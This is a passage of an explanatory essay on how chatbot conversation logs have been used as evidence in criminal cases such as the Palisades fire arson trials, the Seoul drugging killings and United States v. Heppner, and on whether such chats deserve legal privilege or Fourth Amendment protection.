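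The first trial ended in June 2026 without a verdict. *The Palisades Fire arson trial ended in a jury deadlock and mistrial* (Hannah, Watt and Andone) reported that ten jurors favoured acquittal and two favoured conviction. One juror said that the chats proved nothing and that she talked to ChatGPT all the time herself, according to *Prosecutors used a man's ChatGPT logs to try to link him* (Thubron, 2026). She was angry that prosecutors had treated the defendant's use of it as a character flaw.

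A second jury convicted Rinderknecht on 20 November of arson and destruction of property by fire (Phillips and Johnson, 2026, *Verdict reached in retrial over deadly California wildfire arson case*). Jurors at the retrial cited his own testimony as key evidence (Eastman, 2026, *Jury Convicts Jonathan Rinderknecht in Palisades Fire Retrial*), so the chats probably do not explain the different result. The two juries may also have heard different evidence about the fire service, since Firehouse's *Jurors in Retrial of Palisades Arson Suspect May Not Hear* (2026) reported in October that the second jury might not learn of the firefighters' mistakes.

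### The Seoul killings

Police in Seoul first investigated Kim So-young, a 20-year-old woman, on suspicion of injuring men by giving them drinks laced with benzodiazepines, a class of sedative. They changed the accusation to murder after learning that she had asked a chatbot beforehand whether a person could die from taking sleeping pills after drinking alcohol, and then passed the case to prosecutors, according to the Korean news site iNews24. The site did not say whether police got the question from her phone or from the chatbot's provider.

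On 27 August 2026 a district court sentenced her to life imprisonment for murdering two men and injuring three others, and acquitted her of injuring a fourth, according to The Korea Times' *Woman sentenced to life imprisonment for killing 2 men with laced drinks* (2026). Prosecutors had asked for the death penalty, but the judges refused, calling it an extremely exceptional punishment.

Kim denied throughout that she had meant to kill anyone. She said that memories of a past sexual assault had frightened her and that she had drugged the men to stop them touching her.

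### The death of Aurora Tila

Aurora Tila was a 13-year-old girl from Piacenza, in northern Italy, whose former boyfriend was convicted of killing her. In written reasons that reached the press in March 2026, the judges relied on her questions to ChatGPT as proof that he had stalked her before her death. The OECD's *ChatGPT Conversations Used as Evidence in Aurora Tila Stalking and Murder Case*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, collects the Italian headlines. They report that she had asked what a toxic relationship was, how to tell real love from toxic love, and whether she should leave him, but they do not explain how investigators obtained the conversations.

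Because the victim was dead, she could not explain what she had meant or correct a misreading by her family or the police. Suspects, by contrast, can dispute in court how their questions are interpreted, as Kim and Rinderknecht did.

### The first known warrant for a ChatGPT user

Forbes reported in October 2025 on the first publicly known US warrant for a ChatGPT user's data. Homeland Security agents were trying to identify a man who they believed ran websites for sharing child abuse material. While chatting with an undercover agent, the man mentioned that he used ChatGPT and shared some of his questions and its answers. These had nothing to do with the suspected crime. In one, he asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from Star Trek.

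The warrant ordered OpenAI to hand over information about whoever had typed the prompts. By then the agents had already worked out a likely name from personal details the man had let slip in the undercover conversations. Prosecutors charged a suspect with conspiring to advertise abuse material. The warrant shows that police can use a chat to look for its author, but it is weak evidence that they needed to in this case.

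| Case | How investigators got the chats | What they used them for | Latest reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palisades fire | Search warrants for devices and digital records | Motive, and an alleged attempt to create an innocent explanation | Conviction at the retrial, November 2026 |
| Seoul killings | Not reported | Knowledge that the mixture could be dangerous | Life sentence, August 2026 |
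| Aurora Tila | Not reported | The effect of stalking on the victim | Conviction, with the court's reasons reported in March 2026 |
| US warrant | Shared by the suspect, then a warrant to OpenAI | Identifying the user | Suspect charged by October 2025 |

### Who typed the question?

A chat log identifies an account, so investigators must still connect that account to a person. They can check the log's metadata against the locations of the person and the device at the time, or look in the text for details few other people would know.

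Both methods work well in the Palisades case. Rinderknecht sent the cigarette question from the phone he was using to talk to the 911 operator. In November 2024 someone using his account told ChatGPT they had burned a Bible, and Rinderknecht had written the same thing to a relative that August, according to the affidavit. His lawyers reportedly argued about what the chats meant, not who had written them. The same seems true in Seoul, where Kim's reported defence was about her purpose.

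So authorship seems to have been the least disputed of the three steps in these trials. It would be harder to establish on a shared tablet or a family computer that is always signed in. It was also the sole purpose of the American warrant, since the agents already had the questions and wanted to know who had asked them. An unusual question makes that easier, because a provider would find far fewer accounts by searching for Sherlock Holmes and Q than for a pasta recipe. But the name on an account can be false, and payment records are usually better evidence.

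Retellings of a case can also misstate who asked the chatbot questions. The OECD database has a software-written note on each article about Aurora Tila. Most of the notes correctly attribute the questions to her, but the one on the Corriere della Sera report attributes them to the accused. That error reverses the meaning of the evidence, because a boy asking how to cope with a suffocating relationship would look like its victim. Newspapers covering the Israeli case had a milder disagreement about whether the mother alone or both women had asked Gemini.

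An abductor with the victim's unlocked phone could try to make the disappearance look voluntary by asking a chatbot questions about leaving. Police would need to check when the questions were sent and whether the victim still had the phone then.

### What does a question reveal about intention?

A question's value as evidence depends heavily on when the suspect asked it. Kim asked about sleeping pills and alcohol before giving men sedatives in their drinks, so her question could show what she knew when she acted. Rinderknecht's question about cigarettes could not show that he had planned the fire, because he asked it after the fire had started.

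Seoul Shinmun's *‘약물살인’ 김소영 1심 선고로 본 사형 선고의 요건과 의미* (2026) reported that the Seoul court found conditional intent. A killer has conditional intent if they foresaw that death might result and accepted it, even if death was not the aim. Asking whether a mixture can kill is good evidence of foresight but much weaker evidence of acceptance, because somebody might ask in order to avoid killing anyone. ChatGPT's answer would help here, but iNews24 reported only the question.

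The judges used the chat with some care, at least as iNews24 quoted them. They inferred from the question about an overdose that Kim had intended to injure, and found separately that she had foreseen and accepted the deaths. They rejected her explanation by citing her messages on KakaoTalk, a Korean messaging app, which contained no sign of a sexual assault. Prosecutors also said that she had continued to offend while police were investigating her. That is arguably stronger evidence than anything she typed to a chatbot, because by then she would already have seen what the drinks did.

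The cigarette question is more ambiguous. Investigators ruled out a cigarette as the cause because of the weather and how quickly the fire grew, and prosecutors argued that Rinderknecht asked the question to mislead investigators. A cigarette would be an odd excuse, since ChatGPT told him that he would still be at fault, but it might have been worth making because an accident is much less serious than arson.

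The innocent explanation also has problems. Rinderknecht may have been smoking on the hill, seen flames and panicked, but he gave investigators conflicting accounts of whether he had smoked there that night. His lawyers argued that fireworks had started the fire, which does not fit easily with a man worrying about his cigarette, though he may not have known the cause. The screen recording seems better evidence for the prosecution than the question, because few people record their phone screen during an emergency, although a nervous person who expected to be blamed might.

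The older chats are weaker evidence about the night of the fire. Almost six months before it, Rinderknecht asked for a painting that included a burning forest, but many people ask chatbots for pictures of disasters. His lawyer, Steve Haney, made a similar point about Rinderknecht's Google searches for Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing a health-insurance executive. When Haney asked the lead agent whether such a search made somebody an arsonist, the agent replied, "I don't see the connection."

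The same agent testified that in summer 2025 Rinderknecht asked ChatGPT for the home address of the chief executive of DoorDash, a delivery company, and said he was going to kill him. A threat against a named person should be taken seriously, but he made this one months after the fire, after federal agents had already searched his belongings and questioned him. It reveals little about his state of mind on New Year's Eve.

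Italian law defines stalking partly by its effect on the victim, such as lasting anxiety, fear for one's safety or a forced change in habits, so the court in the Aurora Tila case did not need to establish that she intended anything. Her questions about a suffocating relationship are direct evidence of how she felt. They are less direct evidence of what the boy did, because they give only her side and she was asking for advice, not describing each incident. Messages between the two and accounts from people who knew them would be needed to establish what he did.

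### Is the record complete?

With more than 8,000 interactions to choose from, prosecutors could find passages to support many different descriptions of Rinderknecht. The jury necessarily saw only a selection, and the number of alarming messages is hard to interpret without knowing what the rest were about. U.S. Federal Rule of Evidence 106 offers a partial remedy. When one side introduces part of a statement, the other can have the remainder admitted if fairness requires the jury to consider them together.

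Rinderknecht's chats also suggested that files were missing from an account on iCloud, Apple's online storage service. About a week after agents interviewed him and seized his devices, he asked ChatGPT how to make sure that all media and messages were gone from the account, Luciano-Adams reported. ABC's *ATF agent testifies linking arson suspect to dark web and AI use* (2026) described the question as one about video messages. Investigators never obtained the full contents of the account. The lead agent thought that Rinderknecht had been trying to delete everything, which is a natural reading. But outsiders can't know what was in the missing files, and people under investigation may also want to delete things that are merely embarrassing.

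The defence had more success with a gap in the phone records that Rinderknecht did not cause. Agents said that his was the only phone near the origin of the fire, but they had data from only two mobile networks, AT&T and T-Mobile. Verizon had already deleted its records from New Year's Eve when the investigation began on 10 January. Haney argued that agents could have missed other people on the hill. The government's analyst replied that Rinderknecht had said he was alone and that cameras had recorded no other car driving to the trailhead at the relevant time.

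A security guard called by the defence then testified that he had heard fireworks at about midnight and seen a group of teenage boys coming down from the trailhead, according to Hannah and colleagues. His testimony does not show that the boys started the fire, but the lost Verizon records mattered because they might have confirmed or undermined it. Chat logs have the same weakness when only one person's provider has kept them, because police can end up with a detailed picture of that person and almost nothing about anyone else involved.

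### How much should one question change the odds?

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, and 2,000 of them ask in a given year how to disappear. Some are writing novels, some have watched a film about a fugitive, and some have had a bad week. In the same year, 20 users plan and carry out a disappearance, and 10 of them asked the chatbot first.

So 10 of the 2,000 people who asked went on to disappear. That is 0.5 per cent, or 250 times the rate of 0.002 per cent among all users, so people who ask the question are more likely to disappear. But a company that reported everyone who asked would be wrong about 1,990 of them.

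The calculation changes once somebody is missing. Suppose police have 1,000 missing adults, of whom 500 left by choice and 500 were abducted. Real abductions are much rarer, but equal numbers make the arithmetic easier to follow. If half of those who left by choice had asked a chatbot about leaving, that would be 250 people. If abducted people had asked only at the ordinary rate of 2,000 in a million, that would add one more. Of the 251 missing people with such a question in their chat history, 250 would have left by choice.

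That is almost certainly too optimistic. Some people are abducted by a violent partner they were already trying to escape, and they are much more likely than the average user to have asked how to leave. Some abductors may also have typed the question themselves. The result depends heavily on how common these cases are.

| Share of abduction cases with the question in the chat history | Planned departures with the question | Abductions with the question | Chance that a person with the question left by choice |
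|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 per cent | 250 | 1 | 99.6 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 250 | 25 | 91 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 250 | 100 | 71 per cent |

The general rule, known as Bayes' rule, is that the new odds equal the old odds multiplied by a ratio:

odds of a planned departure after reading the chat = odds before × (share of planned departures with the question ÷ share of abductions with the question)

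In the middle row the ratio is 50 per cent divided by 5 per cent, or 10, so even odds become ten to one. If police had first thought an abduction four times as likely as a planned departure, the same question would give odds of ten to four in favour of a planned departure, or about 71 per cent. The question multiplies the odds by ten in both cases, but how confident police should be also depends on what else they know.

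The example leaves out accidents, illness and suicide, and a high chance that the person planned to leave doesn't mean they are probably safe.

If police can trust that a chat history is complete, the absence of the question is also evidence. In the middle row, 250 of those who left by choice and 475 of those who were abducted never asked it, so its absence would lower the chance of a planned departure from 50 per cent to about 34 per cent. But people who plan to leave may well delete their chats first, so police should hardly change their estimate if someone could have cleared the account.

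## Should conversations with a chatbot be confidential?

After police found the women, The Jerusalem Post asked Osher Cohen, whose Israeli company helps people recover hacked accounts, how a chatbot differs from a search engine. He said people give a chatbot more context, test ideas on it and sometimes tell it things they would not say aloud to anyone. A search can show what somebody wanted to know, but Cohen thinks a conversation can also show what they feared and were trying to achieve.

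If that is right, it is a good reason to make police get a judge's approval before reading a chat history, except in an emergency. It is a weaker reason to keep chats out of court altogether, as the law does with what a client tells a lawyer.

### Do people tell a chatbot more?

The women's case is a poor example of Cohen's point, since the reported questions would have revealed about as much in a search bar.

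Most chatbot use looks fairly mundane. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues used software to sort about 1.1 million conversations by topic. Practical guidance, information and writing made up nearly 80 per cent, and relationships and personal reflection 1.9 per cent. In a similar 2025 study of about 4.5 million Claude conversations, Anthropic found that people sought emotional support, advice or companionship in 2.9 per cent.

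Both figures probably understate how much people disclose. Someone who asks for help with a letter to a creditor reveals a debt, but the software may classify the request as writing. The ChatGPT study also left out users who had refused to let OpenAI train on their chats, and some of them may have had more to hide. ChatGPT's users were sending about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, so even 1.9 per cent would be roughly 340 million messages a week.

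Neither study compared people's chats with their searches, and a long search history can also reveal a lot. In 2006 the internet company AOL published the searches of about 650,000 users without their names, and reporters soon identified a woman in Georgia from hers. Cohen is probably right that a single conversation reveals more than a single search, but it is less clear that years of chats reveal more than years of searches.

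Some users also misunderstand who can read what they write. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people in the United States who had used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support. Some wrongly believed that the law protected these conversations as it does those with a licensed therapist. Twenty-one interviews are too few to show how common this mistake is. Elbashan wrote that most users understand the risks and confide in chatbots anyway, citing "studies" without naming any. Better warnings would help people who misunderstand the law but would do little for people who already know the risks.

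Cohen also noted that search engines now have chatbots built in, so people may think they are only searching. A law that protected chats but not searches would depend on a distinction that many users could not see.

### The executive who consulted Claude

In 2025 Bradley Heppner, the former chairman of the financial company GWG Holdings, knew that federal prosecutors were investigating him. He had lawyers, but on his own initiative he used Claude to prepare reports on what he might argue in his defence. That November, FBI agents searched his home with a warrant and took documents and devices. His lawyers told prosecutors that about 31 of the documents recorded exchanges with Claude, and claimed legal privilege for them. The court counted documents, so there may have been fewer conversations than the 31 Elbashan described. Prosecutors agreed not to read the documents until the judge had decided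 whether they were privileged.

Judge Jed Rakoff ruled against Heppner on 10 February 2026 and published his reasons a week later in *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026). He wrote that the question appeared to be new nationwide. Legal privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to obtain or give legal advice, and he thought the documents failed at least two of those requirements, if not all three.

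Claude is not a lawyer, and Rakoff considered that enough to defeat the claim. He also found that the exchanges were not confidential. Anthropic had told users in its privacy policy that it collected their questions and Claude's answers, trained Claude on them, and might disclose them to third parties, including government regulators, even without a subpoena.

Rakoff found the purpose of the exchanges harder to decide, because Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude in order to talk to them, but they had not asked him to use it. If they had, Rakoff wrote, Claude might arguably have counted as the lawyers' agent, as an accountant or other expert sometimes does. Giving the lawyers the reports afterwards did not make the reports privileged. Heppner had also given up any privilege in information from his lawyers by typing it into Claude.

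The argument from the privacy policy is open to criticism because email companies also reserve the right to hand over data, yet an email to a lawyer can still be privileged. A better distinction is that Claude was the recipient of the messages, whereas an email company carries them to the lawyer. Rakoff also relied on Claude's reply to prosecutors that it could not give formal legal advice. That is weak evidence of what Heppner wanted, since a chatbot can attach the same disclaimer to a detailed legal analysis.

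American law separately protects work product, which is material prepared for a lawsuit or trial. Rakoff refused this protection too, because the lawyers had not written or requested the reports, and the reports did not reflect the lawyers' strategy when Heppner made them. The law firm McGuireWoods called this part of the ruling surprising in *Courts Begin to Address AI’s Evidentiary Issues* (2026).

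In May 2026 a jury convicted Heppner of securities fraud, wire fraud, conspiracy and making false statements to auditors. It is unclear whether the Claude documents helped convict him. According to Law360's *USA v. HEPPNER*, Rakoff had suggested in February that using them at trial could be problematic. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced the verdict in *Public Company CEO And Chairman Convicted Of Fraud*, which described an invented debt of $141 million, backdated documents and falsified minutes but did not mention Claude. The case so far gives little support to Elbashan's warning that a chatbot can become the perfect witness for the prosecution.

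Heppner faces up to 20 years in prison on each of three counts and five years on the conspiracy count. The court postponed his 21 October sentencing without setting a new date, according to Kelly (2026), in *GWG’s Heppner hires Puff Daddy’s attorneys as criminal sentencing looms*. He had just changed lawyers and reportedly plans to appeal.

### The Michigan ruling

On the day Rakoff announced his decision, a magistrate judge in Detroit protected a woman's use of ChatGPT from disclosure. She was suing a company called Gilbarco without a lawyer, and Gilbarco had demanded all documents and information about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit.

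In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, Patti (2026) rejected the company's demand because it came 18 days after the deadline for gathering evidence. He gave two alternative reasons: the material was not relevant, or not relevant enough to justify the demand, and it was the plaintiff's work product. He described chatbots as "tools, not persons, even if they may have administrators somewhere in the background". The plaintiff had not forfeited the protection by using ChatGPT, because a person forfeits it only by showing the material to an opponent or making it likely that an opponent will get it.

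Rakoff's and Patti's rulings conflict less than the law firm Akin Gump's *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative AI* (2026) suggests. It describes a split between courts over whether using a public chatbot forfeits work-product protection, but Rakoff found that Heppner had no such protection to forfeit, because no lawyer was involved. Patti did not decide whether a conversation with a chatbot can count as a privileged conversation with a lawyer.

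The judges disagree about whether people can create work product on their own, partly because they applied different rules. The federal rule for civil cases expressly covers documents a party prepares. A similar rule for criminal cases covers a defendant's own documents, but Rakoff held that it applies when the government requests them before trial, not when agents seize them with a warrant. The Michigan plaintiff was also acting as her own lawyer, so protecting her preparation fits Rakoff's view that the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking.

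The rulings still partly conflict, because Rakoff also rejected an earlier New York decision in a civil case that protected material prepared without a lawyer's direction. Someone who has a lawyer but consults a chatbot on their own initiative might therefore keep the chats private in Detroit but have to hand them over in Manhattan. Akin Gump reports that a federal court in Colorado also found that a civil litigant did not lose protection just by using a public AI tool. None of these rulings binds other courts.

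The National Law Review argues that the Heppner ruling depended on consumer privacy terms and the lack of a lawyer's direction, and that changing either would change the analysis. That seems right about the lawyer's direction. Better privacy terms alone would probably not have changed the outcome, since Rakoff thought that Claude not being a lawyer was enough to rule against Heppner.

Neither form of protection fits the questions in the Israeli case. The question about which countries have no extradition agreement with Israel is a legal one, but nothing suggests that the women were preparing for a lawsuit or acting on a lawyer's advice.

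### Does the US Constitution protect a chat history?

Privilege can stop prosecutors from using a conversation even after agents have lawfully seized it. Constitutional privacy protections govern how police may obtain it. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and police normally need a judge's warrant to search.

For decades the Supreme Court held that people lose this protection for information they voluntarily give to a company, a rule lawyers call the third-party doctrine. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), it reasoned that a bank's customer takes the risk that the bank will pass records to the government. Three years later, in *Smith v. Maryland*, it applied the same reasoning to the numbers a person dials. Taken literally, the doctrine would leave most of what people store online unprotected by the Constitution.

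The court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a series of robberies had obtained records of a suspect's movements from phone companies without a warrant. The court held that obtaining seven days of such records was a search. It reasoned that the records were far more revealing than cheques or dialled numbers, and that people did not share them in any ordinary sense, because a phone produces them automatically and modern life is hard to manage without one.

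The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*, ruling by six votes to three on 29 June 2026 that police had carried out a search by obtaining location data from Google, even though the data covered only two hours. After a robbery at a Virginia credit union in 2019, police got a warrant ordering Google to identify phones that had been within 150 metres of the building. Google first produced anonymous data on 19 users, and police narrowed these to nine and then three, whose names Google supplied. The Supreme Court sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

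The government had argued that the users chose to turn on Google's location service. Justice Elena Kagan replied for the majority that almost everything on a smartphone requires such a choice, including sending an email. She wrote that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". She compared the location records to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them.

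The majority in Chatrie did not mention chatbots. In May, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) had reported that federal courts had apparently not decided whether people can reasonably expect privacy in their chat histories. Chatrie makes it more likely that courts will decide they can. According to CyberScoop (2026), the dissenters warned that the ruling would have "seismic" effects on this area of law.

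Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, draw two tests from the decision: whether the data are highly sensitive, and whether the user shared them because they wanted the company to have and use them. Many chats would pass the first test. The second is harder, because someone who asks Gemini a question wants Google's computers to process it and give an answer, but seldom wants Google's staff to read it. A person who asks a maps app for directions is in much the same position.

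Kagan refused to make constitutional protection depend on how many people use a particular service, so it may no longer matter whether chatbots are as much a part of modern life as the phones in Carpenter. Before Chatrie, a panel had argued that they are, according to a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie. That comparison is doubtful, since it is still much easier to live without a chatbot than without a phone.

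A ruling that the Fourth Amendment protects chats would not have helped Heppner, because the agents who searched his home had a warrant. It might not have helped the two women either. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that the amendment did not cover a search of a foreigner's property abroad, and whether it covers a foreigner's data on American servers is unsettled. The Stored Communications Act, which restricts what American companies may disclose, probably protects an Israeli user more.

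### Four proposals

Reformers could change what happens in court, what police need before they can read chats, how long the provider keeps chats, or whether the provider can read them at all. The table applies each idea to the case of a missing person who used Gemini.

| Proposal | Could Google still give police the chats in an emergency? | Could police still read them on a signed-in computer at home? |
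|---|---|---|
| A legal privilege for chats | Probably, since a privilege mainly limits use in court | Probably, for the same reason |
| Stricter warrants | Yes, if the law keeps an emergency exception | Yes, with a judge's approval |
| Shorter retention | Only until Google erases them | Only if the chats are still in the account |
| Chats the provider cannot read | No | Yes, if the history is still there |

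Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for an "AI privilege" in June 2025, a few weeks after a court ordered the company to preserve deleted chats. He argued that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. A privilege would benefit OpenAI by reassuring its customers and giving it a reason to resist demands for their data. Still, people do ask chatbots for medical and legal help, often because they cannot afford a professional. At present, someone who can pay a lawyer to direct their use of Claude may get more protection than someone who cannot.

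One objection to a chatbot privilege is that privileges protect relationships as well as secrets. Rakoff quoted the law professor Ira Robbins, who argues that every recognised privilege requires "a trusting human relationship", such as one with a licensed professional who owes duties to the client and can face discipline. A chatbot holds no licence that could be revoked. A broad privilege would also have kept important evidence out of court in cases such as the Seoul killings, where the defendant had asked a chatbot about mixing sleeping pills with alcohol.

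Supporters can reply that a privilege could protect requests for medical, psychological or legal help but not requests for help with a crime, which lawyers' privilege already excludes. But people mix these subjects. A single conversation might cover debts, depression and how to buy a phone, and a judge would have to read it to decide which parts were protected.

A privilege normally belongs to the person who sought the advice, so police cannot ask for a waiver when that person is missing. Police should be allowed to read the conversation to save a life, but prosecutors should still be barred from using it later, because information can help a search even if it is inadmissible in court.

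Stricter warrant rules would be a smaller change. The digital-rights group EFF argues that police should need a warrant for chat logs, as they do for letters and emails. According to the Congressional Research Service, American investigators may already be seeking warrants for some of this material under the Stored Communications Act. Congress could remove any doubt that the Act covers chatbots by naming them in the text.

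It could also restrict reverse warrants, which make a provider search all its users for those who match a description, such as having typed a certain question. Chatrie left open how much evidence police need before they can search a group. Laperruque and Ringrose set out several possible standards for location searches. Under one, a court would require good reason to suspect everyone in the group. Under another, it would require only good reason to think that each person would supply evidence, as a suspect or a witness. The first would rule out a search for everyone who had asked how to disappear, and the second probably would too, since most of those people would know nothing about the case.

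Police can object that a reverse warrant may be their best chance of identifying an anonymous suspect. The warrant to identify the ChatGPT user who had asked about Sherlock Holmes and Q relied on two distinctive prompts and the chatbot's responses to them. A sensible rule could allow searches that are likely to match one account but not those that would match thousands.

The objection about missing people is easier to answer here. Police may be unable to get an ordinary warrant when nobody suspects a crime, but the majority in Chatrie expressly left room for searches without a warrant in an emergency, and the Stored Communications Act has a similar exception. The greater risk is that police will use these exceptions too readily, as the Israeli figures of about 27 life-saving permits a day suggest. Requiring officers to justify each emergency request to a judge afterwards would discourage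 this without delaying a search.

Shorter retention would protect people from anyone who might later want their chats, including hackers and opponents in a lawsuit. Google keeps temporary chats for up to 72 hours, which suggests that a chatbot does not need months of storage to hold a conversation. But providers use stored chats to investigate abuse, and with shorter retention the evidence may be gone before anybody knows it matters. If Google had erased deleted chats within a day, its copy of the women's conversations could have been gone before their family reported them missing.

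That is a real but limited loss. A shorter retention period for deleted chats would not affect chats that the user had kept, and police could ask the provider to preserve an account as soon as a family reported someone missing. In this case they also had other evidence, including the flight record. People who delete a conversation have also clearly chosen not to keep it. Most will have done so for reasons unrelated to disappearing, and it is hard to justify keeping everyone's deleted chats for months in case one of those people goes missing.

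Making chats unreadable to the provider is harder than protecting ordinary messages. A messaging company can pass on encrypted text without reading it, but a chatbot's model needs readable text to compose an answer. One option is to run a small model on the user's own device. Proton, a Swiss company, encrypts the saved history of its chatbot Lumo so that only the user can open it. Apple processes some AI requests on servers designed to keep no data afterwards and to prevent Apple staff from seeing it.

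Google made a similar change to location data in July 2025, when it moved users' location histories from its servers to their devices. It says it can no longer answer warrants like the one in Chatrie. No court required the change, and it probably protects users more reliably than a legal rule would, because Google cannot hand over records it does not have.

It also removes the emergency exception. If a suicidal person's last messages are on a locked phone that is missing with them, the provider can't give police their content. The provider would also have more trouble noticing a user who was planning to kill someone. Police would still have bank records, phone locations and perhaps a computer at home. Those may be enough to find two people travelling by air, but not someone who has walked into a forest.

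A provider could let users name a trusted contact who could unlock recent chats if they went missing. This would help some families and leave the choice with the user. But a violent partner could insist on being the contact, and then read how the other person had planned to leave.
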